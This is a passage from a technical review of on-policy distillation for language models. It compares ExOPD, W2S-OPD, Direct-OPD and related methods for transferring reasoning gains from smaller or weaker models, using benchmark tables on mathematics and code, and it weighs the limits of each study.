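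They also removed each half of the method in turn. Without reinforcement learning, the model extrapolated changes that came only from its own earlier extrapolations. Within 60 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 2.4% and answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to the limit of 8,000. Without distillation, the extrapolated weights were used directly as the next model. The two Qwen3 models then scored 60.3 and 45.6, almost no improvement over reinforcement learning alone.

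A separate experiment supports lowering the strength as training proceeds. Li and colleagues took checkpoints of the 1.7B model during ordinary reinforcement learning and extrapolated their weights from the starting model. A strength of 2 raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition by 7.3 points for the 50-step checkpoint but lowered it by 15 points for the 100-step checkpoint. At 200 steps, even a strength of 1.5 lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. ExOPD's smaller gain in mathematics with longer-trained teachers may have a similar cause, though those experiments extrapolated log-probabilities rather than weights.

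Li and colleagues did not compare RISE with ExOPD, saying that ExOPD needs a stronger outside model. But the main ExOPD experiments used a teacher trained from the student, so a comparison would have been possible. It would have shown whether renewing the teacher in every round is better than extrapolating once from a finished teacher.

### ExOPD as a baseline in later work

The study that measured style and mathematics tokens also has the widest comparison between plain distillation and ExOPD. It proposes its own method, SD-OPD, which sets the strength of each update by how far the student has moved from its pretrained version and keeps the update only if the teacher favors the same direction. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

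| Teacher and student | Plain distillation | ExOPD | SD-OPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 1.7B | 42.87 | 47.08 | 52.64 | 62.03 |
| Qwen3 30B, 1.7B | 43.15 | 44.97 | 53.14 | 73.82 |
| MiMo 7B, Qwen3 1.7B | 50.65 | 44.40 | 59.29 | 70.20 |
| Qwen3 30B, 4B | 62.79 | 67.10 | 70.55 | 73.82 |
| Qwen3 30B, 8B | 65.74 | 67.04 | 76.11 | 73.82 |

ExOPD beat plain distillation in all four pairs with a Qwen3 teacher but lost by more than six points with MiMo, the only teacher from another family. SD-OPD beat both methods in every pair, and its 8B student outscored the 30B teacher. SD-OPD depends completely on the teacher's check. Without that check, the 1.7B student ended up writing answers of 5 to 13 tokens and scored zero on every test.

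Adding the three pairs in the D²-OPD tests and the four results from REOPD makes twelve comparisons, and ExOPD won nine of them. It lost with MiMo, with the code teacher, and with the 30B teacher and pretrained 8B student. In the last case, the reference was the pretrained student, so the log ratio included differences in size as well as everything the teacher had learned after pretraining. When Fang, Zhong and colleagues paired a 30B teacher with an 8B student that was already post-trained, ExOPD gained 1.3 points. The student's starting point may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different training settings.

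Those settings can change the scores considerably. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also uses ExOPD as a baseline and reports lower scores for it than Yang and colleagues did. All the methods in the paper share one training configuration, so their ranking is meaningful within that setup, but the scores can't be compared directly with the original ones.

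## Building a teacher from weaker models

On-policy distillation usually uses a teacher that is better than the student, but the strongest models have no better teacher. Reinforcement learning doesn't need one, but it takes a lot of compute for a large model, which has to generate huge numbers of practice answers. Developers could instead train a small model and distill it into the large one, but the large model may also learn the small one's limitations. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) distilled a 1.5B model that scored 51.3% on the AIME 2024 competition into a 7B model that scored 56.7%, and the 7B model's score fell to about 50%.

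In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and ends up better than it. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who used small models as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In a typical experiment, a small model labels examples and a larger model trains on the labels. When the larger model outperforms its supervisor, this is probably because it already has much of the relevant knowledge and training on the labels only has to bring it out. But such methods often recover only part of what a strong supervisor would have achieved, according to *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026). Subtracting a second weak model may help, because limitations that the two weak models share mostly cancel.

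### A proxy teacher made of three models

In July 2026, *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* turned this idea into a training method, W2S-OPD. The paper cites DExperts and proxy-tuning as its inspiration and uses their formula to build the teacher. The base model is a frozen copy of the student from before training, and the expert and anti-expert are a pair of smaller models. The student learns by on-policy distillation from this proxy teacher, which exists only as a combination of the three models' logits. At the start, the student is identical to the frozen copy, so it has nothing to learn wherever the two small models agree.

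The student was Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode turned off. The researchers tried three pairs:

- a 4B model after and before reinforcement learning, using the mathematics and code experts from the ExOPD study
- an ordinary 4B model and an ordinary 0.6B model
- one 4B model given a correct solution as a hint, and the same model given a wrong solution in the same format

The table gives average scores on four mathematics competitions, with 32 answers per problem, and three programming benchmarks.

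| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 8B student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4B expert | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Student fine-tuned on the expert's answers | 45.7 | 59.7 |
| Plain distillation from the expert | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| W2S-OPD, 4B after and before reinforcement learning | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| W2S-OPD, 4B and 0.6B | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| W2S-OPD, 4B with right and wrong hints | 18.4 | 58.7 |

With the first pair, the student beat the expert by 3.0 points in mathematics and plain distillation by 5.3. In code, it beat plain distillation but scored slightly below the expert. Each training step took only 20% longer than in plain distillation, despite running three frozen models instead of one, because most of the time goes into generating the answers.

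The expert in the first pair is smaller than the student but scored almost three times as high in mathematics, so this pair only tests whether the student can learn from a smaller model. The other two pairs better test whether it can learn from a worse one, and their gains were much smaller. The 4B and 0.6B models scored 14.9 and 1.7 in mathematics, both below the student, and still raised its score by 6.0 points. Nearly half of that gain came from one of the four competitions, where the score rose from 9.0 to 20.1. The hints raised the mathematics score by 1.4 points, or about 54 more correct answers out of 3,840.

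For these two pairs, the paper compares the trained student only with the untrained one. The hints require a correct solution to each training problem, and anyone who has those solutions could instead fine-tune on them or use reinforcement learning. Without comparisons to these methods, the results show that the hints carry some useful information, but not that they are a good way to use the solutions.

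Some of the improvement may also come from abilities the student already had. Qwen3-4B scored 21.6% on AIME 2024 in these tests but 72.5% in Feng and colleagues' tests, which apparently had long reasoning turned on. If the 8B model is similar, training may have partly restored the long reasoning that the researchers had turned off. The experiments don't show whether the method could improve a model already using its full ability.

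### The strength, the choice of pair and what the student learns

The main tests used α = 1.0 for mathematics and 0.75 for code. With a small α, the proxy teacher was so close to the untrained student that plain distillation worked better. On most benchmarks, performance rose and then fell as α increased, but W2S-OPD beat plain distillation over a wide range of α values.

Replacing the 0.6B model with a 1.7B one reduced the gain in mathematics from 6.0 points to 4.7, so the researchers recommend the pair with the largest difference in ability. However, models that differ more tend to have more extreme log ratios, so the pair with the 0.6B model may simply have steered more strongly at the same α. Tuning α separately for each pair would settle this. In earlier work on decoding, very crude anti-experts did worse because their mistakes differed too much from the expert's.

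The student trained with the first pair on mathematics also improved on graduate-level science questions, from 38.9 to 56.5, compared with 54.4 after plain distillation. On a test of following unusual instructions, plain distillation lowered the student's score from 26.3 to 25.9, while W2S-OPD raised it to 27.0. The second result fits the claim that subtraction removes the small model's limitations, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence.

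A single student also learned from both the mathematics and code experts and scored 52.1 and 61.1. Each training question used only the pair for its own subject, so this did not test the effect of adding two differences at the same token.

To find out what the student learns from each pair, the researchers selected the 1% of tokens with the highest log ratios from 200 mathematics solutions the student had written. An automatic classifier assigned each token to one of eight stages of problem solving. The table shows the percentages for four of them.

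| | Analysing | Planning | Carrying out steps | Giving the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 33.2 | 8.6 | 40.7 | 3.8 |
| After and before reinforcement learning | 40.5 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 2.9 |
| 4B and 0.6B | 44.4 | 12.6 | 27.7 | 2.9 |
| Right and wrong hints | 29.8 | 20.2 | 19.6 | 16.4 |

The paper concludes that the pair of models of different sizes emphasises the solving procedure, while the other two pairs emphasise the framework of the reasoning. This is true when the pairs are compared with one another, but compared with ordinary text, all three put more weight on planning and less on carrying out steps. The hint pair also puts a lot of weight on the final answer, because one copy of the model is given that answer. That part of the signal probably doesn't help with new problems.

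### Using the small model's change as a reward

Feng and colleagues, also in July 2026, used the same kind of pair in Direct-OPD. Instead of building a teacher, they reward the student for each token by the log ratio between the small model after and before reinforcement learning, and subtract α times the KL divergence from the student's starting point. The best distribution for this goal is proportional to

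P·(P⁺/P⁻)^(1/α)

where P is the student's starting distribution. This is the DExperts formula again, but α is now the weight of the penalty, so it is the inverse of the strength in W2S-OPD. An α of 2 here corresponds to a strength of 0.5 there. Feng and colleagues derive the formula for whole answers, but in training they credit each token only with its own log ratio. At a fixed strength, both methods therefore aim at the same distribution for each token.

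Direct-OPD computes rewards for the student's most likely tokens, while W2S-OPD compares the models on the proxy teacher's most likely tokens. Direct-OPD also adjusts the penalty weight α during training. If the average reward is positive, α rises by 1%, which ties the student more closely to its starting point. If the average reward is negative, α falls by 1%. The weight stays between 0.5 and 2.5, which correspond to strengths of 2 and 0.4.

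The main pair was DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, which is R1-Distill-1.5B after further reinforcement learning. The table gives the students' accuracy before and after Direct-OPD.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 24.0 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B student | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
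| R1-Distill-7B student | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B student | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

This is stronger evidence for learning from a weaker model than the first W2S-OPD pair provides, because the 7B and 4B students were better than the small model even after it was trained. A second 1.5B pair, trained on different data, also improved both students it was tried on. However, the transfer was between closely related models. Feng and colleagues describe their students as coming from two families, but the R1-Distill models are built on Qwen models.

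The log ratio became less reliable as the answers got longer. After 40 training steps, a Qwen3-1.7B student trained on answers of up to 2,000 tokens scored 48.8, while one trained on answers of up to 6,000 tokens scored 45.6. Late in a long answer, the text may be unlike anything the small models would generate, in which case their disagreement is a poor measure of quality. Accuracy did not reliably rise with average reward, and the best fixed penalty differed between students.

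Transferring the change took about four hours on eight graphics processors, not counting the small model's own reinforcement learning, which took about 160 hours on 32 processors in Feng and colleagues' comparison. Training the 7B model directly took about 320 hours, so the full process saved about half the time for one student. Further students could reuse the same pair of small models with little extra compute.

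### Comparisons by other researchers

*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested plain distillation and a version with the same reward as Direct-OPD on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Plain distillation from a smaller model did better than the 7B student's decline would suggest. In every pair where plain distillation used a smaller teacher, the student's best score was higher than the teacher's.

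The 0.5B teacher scored 39.8% on a mixture of school and competition mathematics, while the 14B student started at roughly 70%. Every student improved at first, but those with the smallest teacher declined most clearly after their peak. Bao and colleagues report only the highest score each student reached, so their reported results don't show this decline. A student that trains for too long on a weak teacher's signal may therefore end up worse than it was at its peak.

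The next table gives peak accuracy for students whose training traces back to a single reinforcement-trained model, the 0.5B. In the last two rows, each student became the teacher for the next size up. Burns and colleagues had found that using intermediate model sizes in this way could help with chess puzzles.

| | 3B student | 7B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 61.4 | 72.7 | 77.7 |
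| Small model's change as reward | 65.3 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Plain, through intermediate sizes | 60.4 | 70.0–71.3 | 76.8 |
| Change as reward, through intermediate sizes | 64.5 | 74.0 | 79.4 |

Using the small model's change gave a higher peak than plain distillation in nine of ten weak-to-strong pairs. The advantage was two to four points with the 0.5B teacher, but with larger teachers the two methods were within about one point of each other. Chaining through intermediate sizes didn't help. Each combination was run only once, so the smallest differences may be noise, but every chain scored slightly lower.

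Training on the student's own text was much more important. When Bao and colleagues fine-tuned the 14B student on answers written by the 0.5B model before on-policy distillation, its score dropped to near the small model's level. The distillation did not repair the damage, and the student's peak score was 19.4 points lower than without the fine-tuning.

A teacher's score also did not fully predict how much it would help a student. A 7B student reached 77.5% with a fully trained 1.5B teacher that scored 63.6%, but only 73.8% with a partly trained 3B teacher that scored 66.0%.

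Direct reinforcement learning on the student outperformed every method that used a weaker teacher, reaching about 87% for the 14B model. Feng and colleagues had found the opposite with R1-Distill-7B, but they compared the two approaches after the same number of reinforcement learning steps, when the larger model may still have had more to gain. Bao and colleagues conclude that weak teachers are attractive because they let developers train one small expert and reuse it across a model family.

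Park and colleagues compared W2S-OPD and Direct-OPD on the same tasks, with a 4B teacher and an 8B student. They measured scores at five points during training and averaged them over a mathematics competition, a logic puzzle and a text-manipulation task.

| | Average |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 13.21 |
| 4B teacher | 44.00 |
| Direct-OPD | 37.81 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.44 |
| Plain distillation | 45.67 |
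| W2S-OPD | 49.22 |
| Reverse distillation (OPRD) | 60.81 |

W2S-OPD again beat plain distillation, but Direct-OPD did much worse. The two methods have the same target in theory, so the details of training evidently matter a lot. Park and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, which may have suited Direct-OPD less well here. In the D²-OPD tests, Direct-OPD was the second-best method with a 30B teacher.

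Park and colleagues' own method, reverse distillation, combines the pair with checkable rewards. At each token, it computes the change that ordinary reinforcement learning would make to the student's logits, then multiplies the part of that change along the small pair's logit difference by up to 1.5. The student therefore learns faster in the pair's direction if the rewards point the same way, and moves more strongly away from the small model if they point the opposite way. The method makes no change where reinforcement learning would make none, so the small pair is never used as the target.

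The method can't help when all the student's answers to a question are wrong, because reinforcement learning then has no signal to amplify. It outperforms W2S-OPD, but the comparison isn't equal because W2S-OPD with this kind of pair doesn't use correct answers while training the large student.

### What training adds to the sum

W2S-OPD's proxy teacher could also write answers itself, as in proxy-tuning, but the paper reports scores for the student and both members of each pair, not for the proxy teacher. The rise from 17.0 to 51.8 could therefore come entirely from the proxy teacher's logit sum, with training only copying the result into one model. The student could also do better or worse than the proxy teacher.

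In November 2026, *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* reported such a comparison for Direct-OPD. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the negative model was Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The researchers trained the 1.7B model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or instruction following, and saved four versions during training. Using each version as the positive model, they generated answers from the logit sum and also trained a student with Direct-OPD for 100 steps.

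The sum and the trained student scored similarly in mathematics and instruction following, and in code with three of the four versions. With the earliest code version, the sum did substantially worse. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the sum itself, at least for these models. The main benefit of training is that the student can run alone. On the same processor, the student generated 5,600 tokens per second, compared with 2,400 for the three models together.

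This comparison used a modified sum because the plain version had scored lower than the small expert in code. The researchers attributed this to rare tokens with huge ratios, so they ignored increases, but not decreases, for tokens below a minimum probability under both small models. With a minimum of 0.05, "mesmerizing" in the hotel example would keep its base weight instead of getting a hundredfold boost. With this rule, the steered student beat the small expert in code as well.

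Because of this similarity, developers can also choose a teacher with little compute by trying each candidate in the sum before training a student. Scores alone may be a poor guide, though. For instruction following, the researchers chose the version from step 200 because later versions produced shorter, degenerate answers even as their scores rose.

Finally, they used the sum to generate answers, kept those that passed an automatic check, and fine-tuned the student on them. When training on several subjects at once, this method matched or beat the on-policy methods while using about a seventh of the computing time, though it requires a way to check answers. In mathematics, it also worked better than fine-tuning on answers from more capable models, even though those models supplied more correct answers. This may be because the student learns more easily from text close to its own style.

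### Other places for the negative model

One way to use the negative model during distillation is to subtract its logits to build a teacher. Related methods from 2026 use it at different points.

| Method | Positive model | Negative model | Where the negative model enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| W2S-OPD | Small expert, larger model or model with a right hint | Its weaker counterpart | The teacher's logits |
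| Direct-OPD | Small model after reinforcement learning | Same model before it | The reward |
| OPD² | Strong teacher | The teacher's base model | The reward, when plain distillation agrees |
| RLCSD | Student with a right solution | Student with a wrong solution | The size of each token's reward |
| Negative-policy rollouts | Strong teacher | Model smaller than the student | The text used for training |
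| Contrastive on-policy distillation | Strong teacher | Weak teacher | The choice of tokens and the size of each push |

OPD², from *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026), rewards a token by the log ratio between the teacher and the base model it was trained from. *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (2026) explains that this should isolate what the teacher learned after pretraining and reduce the influence of its earlier stylistic habits. But the reward doesn't depend on the student's probabilities, so used alone it would keep shifting probability until one token had all of it. OPD² therefore subtracts the average reward at each position and sets the result to zero if plain distillation would push the token the other way. Roughly, once the student gives a token more probability than the teacher does, plain distillation would lower that probability, so OPD² stops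 raising it.

The hint pair in W2S-OPD is based on *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which used one model as both teacher and student. Earlier researchers had given a copy of the student the correct solution and trained the student to match that copy. Pan and colleagues found that the solution mostly changed the copy's style. Its log-probabilities shifted by an average of 0.263 on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", but by 0.083 on numbers and mathematical symbols. Students trained this way often wrote shorter and shorter answers.

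They add a second copy and give it a wrong solution from one of the student's failed attempts. The prompt presents both solutions as correct, so the changes in style should be similar and mostly cancel. RLCSD then uses the log ratio between the two copies to adjust how much each token contributes to ordinary reinforcement learning, but never to reverse the direction. Pan and colleagues report better results than with reinforcement learning alone on three sizes of Qwen3 and on Olmo 3 7B. Like W2S-OPD, RLCSD needs correct answers to separate right solutions from wrong ones.

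*On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* keeps the reward unchanged but has a model smaller than the student write some or all of the training text. The teacher usually gives this text a lower probability than the student does, so the average reward is negative and the student learns to avoid patterns typical of the small model. Good tokens can still receive a positive reward. Every reward is zero once the student matches the teacher, so the negative model changes how the student learns while the goal is still to match the teacher.

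With long reasoning turned off, this raised a 1.7B student's mathematics average from 48.3 to 56.3 and a 4B student's from 62.2 to 70.5, compared with plain distillation. With long reasoning on, the average gains across subjects were only about one to two points. The 1.7B student reached 56.3 without writing any of its training text, which seems to conflict with Bao and colleagues' finding about the value of a student's own text. However, their students learned to imitate a weak model's answers, whereas a strong teacher judged the students here.

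*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the student with a strong teacher and a weak teacher at every token. It pushes a token's probability up only if the strong teacher gives the token a clearly higher probability than the student does and the weak teacher gives it a clearly lower one. It pushes the probability down in the reverse case and leaves all other tokens alone. The log ratio between the two teachers' probabilities sets the size of the push, up to a fixed limit. Both gaps in probability must exceed a minimum, so a very rare token can't qualify through a large ratio alone.

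Hou and colleagues first tested whether a weak model's preferences reveal bad choices. They let one of the teachers take over for four tokens wherever the three models' probabilities fell in the right order. Accuracy tended to rise when the strong teacher took over and fall when the weak one did. But they had chosen 50 problems that the weak teacher failed in all eight attempts, which partly explains the harm from its takeovers. They similarly filtered the mathematics and instruction training questions, keeping those that the strong teacher could solve and the weak one could not.

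They also compared their method with W2S-OPD, apparently using the strong and weak teachers as its pair. The first two columns give the share of 173 competition problems that the student solved at least once in 16 attempts. The last column gives exact matches on a reading test where some questions have no answer.

| | 1.5B student, mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Llama 3.2 3B, reading |
|---|---|---|---|
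| Before training | 69.36 | 53.18 | 54.20 |
| Strong teacher | 75.72 | 65.32 | 67.07 |
| Best plain distillation | 75.14 | 56.07 | 67.36 |
| W2S-OPD | 72.83 | 57.80 | 3.40 |
| Contrastive distillation | 77.46 | 65.32 | 68.97 |

Contrastive distillation beat the best plain version by only four problems for the 1.5B student but by 16 for Qwen3-1.7B. These strong teachers were all better than their students, so the tests don't show whether the method could improve a model that has no better teacher.

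The Llama result is a reason for caution about W2S-OPD, whose original experiments used only Qwen3 models. The student began to format its answers so badly that the automatic checker rejected nearly all of them. Even when Hou and colleagues ignored formatting, the student scored 34.69, almost 20 points lower than before training. W2S-OPD did raise the same student's instruction-following score from 17.81 to 19.77, so it did not fail on every task. In both tests, the paired Llama models differed in release as well as size, so the differences between their logits may have reflected formatting as well as ability.
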